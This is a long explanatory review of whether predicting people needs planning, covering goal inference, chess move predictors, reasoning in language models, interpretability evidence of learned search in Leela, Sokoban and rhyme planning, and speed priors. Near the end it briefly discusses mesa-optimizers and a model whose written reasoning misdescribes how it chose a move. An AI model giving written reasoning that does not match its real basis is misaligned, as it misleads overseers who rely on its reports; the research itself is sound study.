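A neural network can learn to infer a goal directly from a path. A designer could train one for the courier's town by picking destinations at random, using a planner to generate routes to them, adding some mistakes, and adjusting the network until it identifies the destinations correctly. The planner then runs only to produce the training routes, which is amortization applied to goal inference. With recordings of real couriers, the designer would not need a planner, because the couriers would have already planned the routes themselves.

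Such a network usually recognises only the goals it was trained on. In 2025, Matan Shamir and Reuth Mirsky presented GRAML, which relaxes this limit. It learns to represent each path as a list of numbers, so that paths to the same goal have more similar lists than paths to different goals. It can then recognise a new goal from a single example path, by checking which goal's example is most similar to the observed path.

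However, the examples only help while the environment stays the same. If the town closes a bridge, people heading for the bakery will take routes that resemble none of the stored examples. Inverse planning can work out the new routes from the updated map alone.

### Where the planning went

The methods differ in when they plan and in what they lose by planning less:

| Method | Planning while inferring the goal | Main cost or limit |
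|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning by value iteration | None after preparation, which solves one problem per goal | Preparation may never finish in large problems |
| Nested fixed point | One solved problem per guess of the costs | Slow when there are many states |
| Choice frequencies | None | Imprecise when some choices are rare |
| Plan recognition with a planner | Two planner calls per goal | Fails after irreversible mistakes |
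| Landmarks | None | Weak when plans share few necessary steps |
| Short searches | A little, whenever a plan runs out | Slower and less accurate in small problems |
| Trained recogniser | None | Needs new examples when the environment changes |

A system can infer a goal without running a planner, by using choice frequencies, landmarks or a trained recogniser. But none of these methods can use the goal to predict the next action in an unfamiliar situation. If an observer has inferred that the courier is going to the bakery and then learns that the bridge has closed, the observer still has to work out which way the courier will turn.

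## How well goal models and policy models predict people

Researchers can compare goal models and policy models by giving both the same records of behaviour and scoring them on decisions that neither has seen. They usually report prediction loss or accuracy, the share of decisions where the person took the action the model rated most probable. Accuracy doesn't measure how confident the model was, so a model's loss can improve while its accuracy stays the same.

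### Catching a ball

Skilled fielders in baseball and cricket usually reach a high ball in time to catch it. A goal model of a fielder works out where the ball will land and predicts a run to that spot. Gigerenzer (2021), in *Embodied Heuristics*, contrasts this with a policy model called the gaze heuristic. Under this rule, once the ball is high, the fielder keeps looking at it and adjusts running speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. Earlier in the flight, the fielder runs so that the ball's image rises at a constant rate.

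Some geometry explains why. Without air resistance, a ball with a flight time of T seconds is g t (T − t) / 2 above the fielder's eyes after t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If it is coming straight toward a fielder who is already in the right place, at horizontal speed v, its distance is v (T − t). Dividing the height by the distance gives the tangent of the angle of gaze:

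tan(angle) = g t / 2v

The tangent therefore grows steadily, by about 0.43 every second for a ball that starts 40 metres away and takes 3.5 seconds to arrive. If the ball will instead land ten metres behind the fielder, the tangent grows by 0.48 in the first second and 0.81 in the next. A fielder who sees the growth speed up should run back, and one who sees it slow down should run forward. Neither needs to estimate g, v or T. In the 1990s, Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed skilled fielders and found that they ran at speeds that kept the tangent growing steadily.

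Gigerenzer lists several predictions that distinguish the two models. Under the goal model, the fielder knows where the ball will land, runs straight there at full speed, and waits. Under the gaze heuristic, the fielder catches the ball while running, sometimes runs in a slight arc, and doesn't need to know the landing point. The experiments he cites support the heuristic on every point. The arc is especially informative because a fielder who knew the landing point would have no obvious reason to take a longer path.

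Gigerenzer uses these results against Friedman's defence of as-if assumptions, because here the psychologically more realistic model also predicted better. But the goal model assumes that the fielder can estimate the ball's speed and direction accurately and wants to arrive as early as possible. A goal model of a fielder with imperfect vision makes different predictions. The review *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a calculation of the best way to run when vision is noisy and reactions are delayed. If the fielder has enough time to keep watching the ball, the best run matches the four main catching heuristics, even though the calculation never uses the angles they rely on. With less time, predicting where the ball is going works better.

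Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, found evidence that people predict where a ball will land. In virtual reality, 11 people ran to meet a ball under normal gravity or gravity 10% stronger or weaker. Heuristics based only on angles have no term for gravity. In the alternative model, the fielder keeps predicting the landing point from the ball's apparent motion, its known size and normal gravity. If gravity is 10% weaker than normal, this fielder will expect a 3.5-second flight to last 3.15 seconds and a ball coming straight at them from 40 metres away to land four metres short. The participants' paths, speeds and timing fitted this model well. However, the ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight and participants had to estimate when it would come down, so the task may have encouraged them to predict.

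The gaze heuristic also doesn't cover how a fielder decides whether to chase the ball. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) tried extending a version of it with limits on how fast a fielder can run and accelerate. They concluded that people use some other method to judge whether a ball is catchable.

### Predicting chess moves without search

Online chess provides far more data than ball-catching experiments, and the players' main goal is clear. A chess engine can serve as a goal model of a player who wants to win and almost always finds a very good move. Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues found in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) that existing engines did not predict human moves well. They then trained Maia, a family of nine neural networks, on games between people. Each network covers a different range of ratings and predicts a move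 directly from the position, without a search program, although it might learn to search internally. Maia predicted human moves much more accurately than the engines did.

The engines' failure is evidence against assuming that people play almost perfectly, but it doesn't show that they choose moves without looking ahead, since a goal model can also describe a limited planner.

Later networks improved on Maia. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a network called Allie on 91 million games from the website Lichess. They tested it on 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for all their moves. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, used the same test for their Maia-3 networks:

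| Model | Year | Search program | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 2020 | No | 51.6% |
| Allie | 2024 | No | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 2024 | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small version | 2026 | No | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 2026 | No | 57.1% |

The largest Maia-3 model uses no search and has less than a quarter as many parameters as Allie, but it is more accurate than Allie with search. GPT-3.5, an older general-purpose language model, scored 53.7% on the same positions, better than Maia.

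Maia-3 receives the last seven positions as well as the current one. In the small version, this history raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, with most of the gain at low ratings. The history would barely help predict a perfect player, whose best move depends on the current position and a few details such as castling rights. A real person's earlier moves can reveal a plan they are still following or a weakness that is likely to show again.

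None of these scores is close to 100%. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weak and intermediate players are easy to model but inconsistent, so accuracy levels off at around 50%. A model that predicts half of a beginner's moves may therefore have little room to improve.

### Adding search to an imitator

A predictor can also combine the two approaches by starting from what people usually play and then checking where those moves lead. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, did this with three Maia networks and a similar network for Go. Their program tries out 50 continuations from each position. At each step of a continuation, it explores the move a with the highest value of

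Q(s, a) + c τ(s, a) √(Σ N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1)

Q is the search's estimate of the move's expected result, τ is the probability that the human-trained network assigns to the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The constant c determines how closely the search follows human habits.

For example, suppose the search has made 25 trials, including 14 of a move with a human probability of 60% and four of a move with a human probability of 20%. The second term is then 0.2c for both moves. When moves look equally good, the search therefore tries them roughly in proportion to how often people play them. If one looks better, the search shifts toward it, and a smaller c makes the shift larger. The program predicts the move it has tried most often.

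The table shows how often it predicted the human move, with a standard error of about 0.1 points or less:

| Players | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

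A little search improves every prediction, but search that gives too little weight to human habits makes predictions worse than no search at all. In a related test, the best setting for players rated about 1900 reduced the prediction loss from 1.440 to 1.418 nats per move, a total reduction of about 1.3 bits over 40 moves.

Jacob and colleagues found a similar pattern in a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation. Standard search methods predicted expert players poorly. A search that stayed close to an imitation policy predicted them as well as the imitation policy did, and played much better.

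Search affects playing strength more than accuracy at predicting people's moves. Zhang and colleagues gave Allie a search that tries more continuations when the network expects a person to think for longer. This raised its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. In games against people rated about 2500, however, Allie performed at a rating of 2528 with search and 2136 without it. One blunder can lose a game while barely changing average accuracy over 40 moves, so a model with good average accuracy may still be wrong about the moves that decide the game.

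### Stronger players and longer thinking

Jacob and colleagues' best search setting added 0.2 points of accuracy for players rated 1100 and 1.1 points for players rated 1900. Allie's search improved its accuracy only for players rated 2300 and above. Both results fit the idea that stronger players look further ahead, so a model has to search further ahead to predict their moves.

Maia-3 outperformed the version of Allie that uses search, and its largest gains were on very strong players, so some of the apparent need for search may have come from the weakness of earlier networks. Monroe and colleagues also found that enlarging the network improved predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones. Strong players seem to take more computation to predict, but a larger network can supply some of it without an explicit search.

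Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, tested whether search still adds anything to Maia-3. In this system, Maia-3 proposes its 16 most likely moves, the engine Stockfish scores each by searching ahead, and a small network uses the scores to adjust the probabilities. To isolate the effect of search, Carlson trained two versions on the same data, one with Stockfish's scores and one without. A similar pair used a Go program. The table shows how much the search scores reduced the prediction loss:

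| Players | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|
| Chess, 2800–2900 | 2.3% |
| Chess, 2900–3000 | 5.1% |
| Chess, above 3000 | 9.6% |
| Go, amateurs ranked 5–6 dan | −0.1% |
| Go, amateurs ranked 7 dan and above | 0.0% |
| Go, professionals in 2014–15 | 1.8% |
| Go, professionals in 2025 | 2.2% |

The chess version without Stockfish's scores was only about 0.5% better than Maia-3, so additional training on elite games does not explain these gains. After longer training, the full system predicted 66.1% of moves in blitz games by players rated above 3000, compared with 60.1% for Maia-3 alone. The system had no search scores for blitz games by players below 2800, so its results on those games do not show whether search would help.

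Carlson argues that the scores capture the calculation that experts do and the network lacks. The gain was largest, at 41%, in positions where Maia-3's top move was a mistake and the player chose Stockfish's top move instead. This figure needs some caution because it covers only positions selected by what the player did. Any model that shifts probability toward Stockfish's top move will do better where people played that move. In roughly half of all positions, people played a different move, and the scores made predictions about 4% worse. The overall gains in the table do not have this problem.

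Even so, the gains do not prove that elite players search the way Stockfish does. Players may recognise good moves by patterns that Maia-3 has not learned. Maia-3's training grouped together all games with an average rating above 2600 and gave them no more weight than a single 100-point range lower down, so a network trained mainly on elite games might close some of the gap. Players who secretly consult an engine would also make search look better at predicting people. Carlson removed known engine accounts and accounts that Lichess had flagged, which made up 76% to 98% of the original data above 3000, but some cheaters may remain. The professional Go games from 2014–15 avoid this problem because no Go program at the time could have helped a professional choose moves.

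Evidence on whether search helps more when players have longer to think is weaker. In Jacob and colleagues' data for players rated about 1500, search added 0.2 points of accuracy in games with three minutes per player. It added 0.7 points both in games with ten minutes and in games with 15 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. The approximate standard errors range from 0.17 to 0.37 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Carlson's full system improved on Maia-3 by 4.1% when players had less than ten seconds left and by 2.6% when they had more than a minute. But time left on the clock doesn't measure how long a player spends on a move, and this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search.

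Knowing the individual player, by contrast, helps more with weaker players. Carlson described each player's style with 32 numbers learned from their earlier games. This reduced the loss by 1.4% for club players rated 1000–1250, compared with 0.3% for those rated 2250–2500. Weaker players choose from a wider range of moves, which leaves more room for personal habits.

### A planning model against a network

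In the chess studies, search corrected a network that already imitated people. Research on a simpler game compared a complete planning model with a network. The game is a larger version of tic-tac-toe, played on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first player to get four in a row wins. It has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions.

Bas van Opheusden and colleagues developed the planning model, which they published in 2023. It chooses a move as follows:

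1. Ignore some features of the board at random, to represent lapses of attention.
2. Score the possible moves by counting patterns such as two or three pieces in a row, with some random error, and discard the poor ones.
3. Follow the most promising move, assume that the opponent makes the best reply, and update the score.
4. Repeat for the line that now looks best, then play the move with the highest score.

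When the researchers fitted this model to people's games, they found that stronger players planned further ahead.

In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) tested the planning model on 10.9 million games from a mobile app. They also trained 25 networks of different sizes to predict moves directly from the board. The largest predicted 41.7% of moves correctly, with a loss of 1.87 nats per move. The planning model's loss was 0.30 nats higher, so it typically gave the actual move about three quarters of the probability that the network did. Kuperwajs and colleagues used positions where only the network was right to design three improvements to the planning model. The best one reduced its loss by 0.03 nats, a tenth of the difference.

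The policy model, a neural network, is clearly more accurate here, but it has far more parameters than the planning model, and the comparison does not adjust for this. The gap in accuracy shows that people's moves contain patterns that this planning model misses. This does not mean that people don't plan, because a network can learn to predict moves that people chose by planning. The data come from casual games against computer opponents that used the planning model, and people may play differently against each other.

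A planning model can be useful even when it predicts less accurately than a network. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* used the same model to study how brain damage affects different parts of planning. The model has separate components for judging positions and for looking ahead, so researchers can ask which of them has changed, whereas a network's weights aren't labeled by function.

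### Drivers and the amount of data

A network can learn most of the patterns in people's moves from ten million games, but a robot that has just met someone has much less data. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compares two approaches to this problem for a self-driving car that has to deal with a human driver. One treats the driver as a black box and learns directly how the driver acts, while the other models the driver as an agent with goals. The researchers tested the goal model both when its assumptions about the driver were ideal and when they were wrong in various ways.

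The goal model needed much less data and performed better when the car met situations unlike those in the training data. With enough data, however, the black-box model became more accurate. The ideal case requires researchers to know exactly how the driver makes decisions, but Swamy and colleagues point out that assumptions about real people will inevitably be wrong.

A standard approximation in statistics explains the pattern. Fitting k adjustable numbers to n observations adds about k/(2n) nats to the loss of each new prediction. For a black-box model with 1,000 adjustable numbers, the added loss is about 5 nats per prediction after 100 observations and 0.05 nats after 10,000, though the approximation is rough at 100. A goal model with only a few adjustable numbers has almost none of this loss, but any wrong assumption adds loss that more data cannot remove. If that loss is 0.05 nats, the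 black-box model overtakes the goal model after about 10,000 observations. If it is 0.3 nats, as in four-in-a-row, the black-box model needs fewer than 2,000.

This calculation assumes that situations stay the same. When they change, as when the courier's bridge closed, a goal model whose assumptions are slightly wrong may predict better than a black-box model with far more data.

### Describing people with short programs

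Some behaviour is regular enough to describe with much less than a network and without a planner. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) presents a method called ROTE, which predicts people using short computer programs. It works in three steps:

1. Show a language model what a person has done so far and ask it to write several programs that could have produced those actions.
2. Use Bayes' rule to give more weight to programs that fit the actions well.
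3. Run the programs in the current situation and combine their predictions according to their weights.

For the courier, one program might be "collect a parcel from the depot, deliver it, then return", and another might be "patrol the main street and turn round at each end". If the courier walks past the depot without stopping, the second program becomes more probable. The method resembles inverse planning, but its hypotheses are routines instead of goals, and testing one requires running a program rather than solving a planning problem.

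The researchers tested ROTE in grid worlds and in a simulator of household tasks. They also recorded people playing and asked other people to predict what the players would do. ROTE predicted the players' actions about as well as the human observers and better than every other method tested, even from short and noisy records.

This success counts against the assumption that predicting a person from a few observations requires a planner. But the line between programs and planners is not sharp. A program that tells the courier to "go to the depot" still needs a way to get the courier there, which could be a wall-following rule or a route-finder. The language model that writes the programs also does a lot of computation, and it learned from text by people who can plan. The grid worlds are also simple, so matching human observers there is much easier than predicting how an engineer will design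 a bridge.

### Do observers expect habits?

The human observers in these studies may not always use goal models. A habit depends on what a person's actions led to in the past, so it can continue after it stops serving their goal. Suppose a courier has turned left out of the yard every morning for years, and then the depot moves to the right. A goal model predicts a right turn as soon as the courier knows about the move, while a habit model predicts that the courier will sometimes still turn left, especially at first.

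*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) argues that the usual account of how people understand each other is incomplete because it treats every action as the result of a rational plan. In a series of studies, the researchers found that observers also take habits into account. So people appear to use both kinds of model and to have some sense of when each applies.

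Their findings are about what observers believe, and observers can be wrong about how people behave, whether they expect a habit or a plan. But if observers switch between these two expectations, a planner with random errors is an incomplete model of how people predict each other. Random errors would make the courier turn left occasionally on any day, whereas a habit would make a left turn most likely just after the depot moves.

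### Language models with and without reasoning

Language models can also use more or less computation to make a prediction, by answering at once or by first writing out their reasoning step by step (chain-of-thought). If predicting people required working through their problems, step-by-step reasoning should make the predictions more accurate. Results from recent studies are mixed, and most of these studies test whether language models choose as people do, which is only indirect evidence about how well they predict people.

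The clearest benefit of goal models comes from a strategy game. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) used the inspection game, in which each player tries to guess what the other will do. For example, an employer decides whether to check on an employee, and the employee decides whether to work. Language models scored higher when a prompt made them reason about their opponent's next action before choosing. The study also fitted several models to people's choices. The best was a fairly elaborate goal model in which players consider how their own choices will change what the opponent expects. It fit better than a fixed strategy without any learning.

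*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared models trained to reason at length with models that were not, using questions about what characters in a story believe or intend. The reasoning models did not consistently do better, and their longer answers tended to fail more often. Limiting the length of their reasoning improved their results, while asking the other models to reason step by step improved theirs. This suggests that a moderate amount of reasoning may work best, as a moderate amount of search did in chess.

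Reasoning can also make a model more capable without making it more like a person. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people and language models chose their own goals while learning a game. People resembled their closest human match more than any language model resembled its own. Asking the models to reason step by step had little effect on which goals they chose, but raised their learning scores above human level. A model like this would be poor at predicting what a person will try next, even though it would be very good at working out how to achieve a given goal.

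*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) also tested Centaur, a version of the language model Llama fine-tuned on human choices from psychology experiments. On a new task that involved gathering evidence and then making a choice, Centaur performed near chance, no better than comparable Llama models, and its pattern of choices was far from people's. Extended reasoning improved eight other models' final choices much more than their evidence gathering. Centaur's result resembles the black-box driver model's weakness in unfamiliar situations, and shows that training on many human choices does not guarantee good predictions on a new task.

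Most of the language models named in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may give different results. A more direct test would have the same model predict the same people's choices with and without reasoning, and separate hard problems from easy ones. If the chess results carry over, reasoning should help most with people who think carefully about hard problems, and may make predictions worse when people act quickly or from habit.

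## Whether networks trained to predict or act learn to search

To find out whether a network such as Maia-3 has learned to search internally, researchers study its activations, because its accuracy can't show this. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some fact, such as a future move, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can replace some activations with those from a different input ("patching"), set them to zero, or add a vector that represents a different answer ("steering"). If the output then changes in the expected way, the information was affecting it.

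### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, normally combines a network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone. The network turns a position into a probability for each legal move in a single pass through 15 layers, and it plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test which squares affect its choice of move.

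Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers changed each position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that Leela's top move changed. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original one, one square at a time.

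The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Patching the most sensitive square other than the changed square and the first move's square lowered them by only 0.55, which turns 50% into 37%. The choice of the first move therefore depended on something the network had computed about the third.

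The network moves information between squares with components called attention heads. One head often copies information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the number that controls this transfer to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also identified the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of an untrained copy of the network.

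These experiments follow one line of play, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using puzzles in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as we would expect if it compared where the two lines lead. Cruz also found weak traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, but concedes that the results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

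Look-ahead does not always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would play if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the correct move but the final output did not. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Patching and probing gave much the same results as before, so the look-ahead was still working. Steering the network away from safe play led it to solve 71.7% of these puzzles.

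Leela's policy network learned by matching how often a tree search, guided by an earlier network, examined each move, rather than by trying to win. Its training task was therefore to predict a planner, and it developed look-ahead while learning to do so. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on the puzzles the network gets wrong, the search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so these errors are also failures to predict the search.

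### Building and revising plans in Sokoban

The clearest case of learned search is a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. It learned by reinforcement learning, from rewards for solving puzzles, and its designers gave it no planner or model of what its actions do. It runs its three layers three times before each move and carries activations over from one move to the next.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Together, these directions form routes that connect boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. When a route is blocked, the network replaces it with a longer one or sends the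 box to a different target. When the researchers made the player wait for five moves at the start, the plans continued to improve.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans affect the network's moves by building puzzles with a short route and a long one. When they steered the network's third layer to represent the long route, the player took it 98.8% of the time. In puzzles with two routes for a box, steering worked 80.6% of the time. Steering with random vectors of similar size worked 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively.

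Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure from the weights of a similar network:

1. The network stores routes in grids of activations, each of which stands for one direction. A high value on a square means that a box there will go that way.
2. Some weights extend each route square by square. They favour going straight on, so routes turn mainly when something is in the way.
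3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps. Another route can then take its place.
4. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

When the researchers cut the connections between two of the directions, both rival routes stayed active. When they erased what the 59 route grids had stored from earlier moves, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other grids. They also multiplied the weights in step 2 by 1.4, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

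Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer and that such networks are now known to exist. But the network has no explicit objective behind its preference for short routes, even though the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step. Its stored values do not measure a route's length. It tends to choose shorter routes because they connect first, much as the courier's breadth-first search reaches near squares before far ones.

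### Planned words in language models

Language models are the closest case to a predictor of people, because they are first trained to predict text that people wrote. Predicting even a single word can require looking ahead. In the discussion of *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, an Anthropic researcher gives the example of a model answering "An astronomer" when asked who studies the stars. To predict "An" instead of "A", the model must already have determined that the next word starts with a vowel.

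In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before it wrote the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word also affected the words before it. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

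Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested the idea on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they steered each model toward a different rhyme. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as reliably as they normally rhymed, and the words leading up to it changed as well. One model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but after steering toward "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Models trained only to predict text showed signs of planning, as did versions trained further to follow instructions, so learning to predict text is enough to produce this kind of planning.

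A simpler explanation for some of this evidence is that the model looks back at the last word of the first line whenever it needs a rhyme, without preparing one at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme well. But patching the line break substantially affected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, changing it up to 63% of the time. In the others, the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line, so a probe alone would have wrongly suggested that most of these models prepare a rhyme at the line break.

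The planning that researchers have found is also short-range. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Models that planned internally represented a word such as "accountant" before writing it, and this caused them to write "an" first. Larger models were better at this. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

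In Claude's couplet, two possible endings were active at once, but none of these studies shows a model composing a line for each ending and choosing the better one. The evidence supports a simpler process, in which a model settles on a target word, which then influences the words before it.

### How far a network can search in one pass

Leela and most language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. Each layer combines information from different parts of the input once, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps a network can compute before it produces an output.

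In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on networks of points joined by one-way links. Given a network, a start and a goal, the transformer had to name the next point on a path to the goal. Randomly generated examples rarely require looking more than a step or two ahead, and a transformer trained on them did badly when the goal was farther away. A transformer trained on examples that covered all distances evenly, with the useful shortcuts removed, was almost always right.

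Saparov and colleagues then traced how the successful transformers worked. For each point, the network stores the set of points reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets, so that if B is reachable from A and C from B, the network records that C is reachable from A. The distance covered can double with each layer, as it did with each round of joining the courier's routes.

A transformer can look many steps ahead with few layers if each added layer roughly doubles the distance. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer with k layers that can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead. That is nine steps for six layers and 1,025 steps for 13 layers, more than the longest possible shortest route in the courier's town. But *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size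 can decide in one pass whether two points are connected in networks of every size.

The Sokoban network gets around the limit by running the same layers again and keeping what it has already computed. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses transformers that loop in a similar way.

### What written-out reasoning adds

A language model can also do more steps of computation by writing out intermediate results, because each word it produces becomes part of the input to the next pass. To find the courier's route, for example, it could write down each square's distance number in turn, working it out from the numbers of the neighbouring squares. Each number takes only a small calculation, and the model can continue for as many squares as the town has.

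According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer that can write an unlimited number of intermediate steps can carry out any computation that a computer can. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a transformer gains little computational power if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but much more if it grows in proportion to the length.

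These results show what suitable weights could do, but training may not find those weights. Saparov and colleagues also trained transformers to write out a search that follows one path and backs up at dead ends. Three layers were enough for every size of problem they tested, but larger problems were harder to learn, and making the transformers bigger did not help. Their transformers were tiny compared with current language models. More recently, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* proved that gradient-based training can teach a transformer to search if the written-out examples are chosen carefully.

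Written plans can also be misleading. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined a language model that had learned a game on a three-by-three board by reinforcement learning. In one position, the model wrote that its move would force the opponent to block and so lead to a win. The move was the best available, but in the same text the model miscounted the pieces and misdescribed the rows. The paper attributes the good move to prompt features the model had learned to use, and finds little sign of a search based on the actual board.

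### Which of these networks are internal optimizers

The answer depends on which of the three definitions one uses:

| Network | What training rewarded | Searches by an explicit objective | Selects among candidates | Takes many goals and returns plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's policy network | Matching a tree search | Not shown | Probably, in some positions | No, its goal is always to win |
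| Sokoban network | Solving puzzles | Yes, apart from its preference for short routes | Yes, among partial routes | Only for different layouts of boxes and targets |
| Language models writing couplets | Predicting text, often followed by further training | Not shown | Not shown, though two endings can be active | Only in a weak sense, with a rhyme as the goal |
| Small transformers on path problems | Naming a correct next point | Doubtful, since they merge sets without scoring paths | Doubtful, for the same reason | Yes, one step at a time |

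The case for search is strongest for the Sokoban network, but it was not trained to predict anyone. The small transformers come close to meeting Wentworth's definition because they accept any goal in the network of points, though they may never compare two paths. The language models learned to predict people, but the evidence that they search is the weakest of the three.

### Predicting another agent's choice

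None of these studies isolates a planner that a network uses to predict another agent's choice. Leela comes closest, since it learned to predict a search program. But that program almost always looks for the best move, so predicting it and playing well are nearly the same task. The experiments therefore can't show whether Leela represents what a particular player will do or only which moves are good.

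Tests of behaviour can show whether a language model's predictions follow consistently from goals, but they too leave open whether it used planning to make them. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026), for example, varied an imaginary agent's costs, desires and beliefs, and compared the language model's predictions with those of a model of how people combine the three through rational planning.

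The original Maia networks would be better to study, because they learned to predict people at different skill levels. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* reports that adding a tree search made their predictions worse, but this doesn't rule out look-ahead inside the networks.

An experiment could use positions with a tempting move that loses to a reply three moves later. Players rated 1100 often choose the tempting move, while players rated 1900 more often avoid it. If a network trained to predict the weaker players represents the line they hope for, and patching that line changes the predicted move, it is using the players' plan to predict their move. If it represents the losing reply and still predicts the tempting move, it has looked further ahead than the players. If it represents neither, it is probably predicting the mistake from the pattern on the board.

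## What a speed prior favours

Experiments on trained networks show only what particular training methods produced. A more general approach is to specify what a learner penalises in its models and work out which model has the lowest total penalty. The sum of description length and prediction loss does not include running time. A speed prior adds a penalty for it, usually one bit for every doubling.

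### Weighting programs by length and time

In the theory behind speed priors, the hypotheses are computer programs and the data are a string x that some of them print. The length-only prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). The probability of x is the total weight of all programs whose output starts with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ)

The universal prior M(x) is the chance that a computer prints the data x when its program comes from random coin flips. Every extra bit halves a program's weight. If a model predicts the data imperfectly, the program needs extra bits, equal to the prediction loss, to specify what actually happened. So the model with the smallest sum of description length and prediction loss gets the most weight. No computer can calculate M exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will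 ever print x.

Leonid Levin's measure of cost adds the logarithm of t, the number of steps the program takes to print x:

cost = ℓ + log₂ t

A thousand steps add about 10 bits to a program's penalty, a million add 20 and a billion add 30. A program that is 100 bits shorter than another can run 2^100 times as long and still have the same penalty.

This exchange rate reflects how long it takes to find a program by search. Someone who can check solutions, but doesn't know which program produces one, can run all programs in turn and give each half as much time as a program one bit shorter. This takes at most about 2^ℓ × t steps, where ℓ and t are the length and running time of the best program for the task. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) states this bound, which goes back to Levin and Solomonoff. Levin's cost is the logarithm of this bound.

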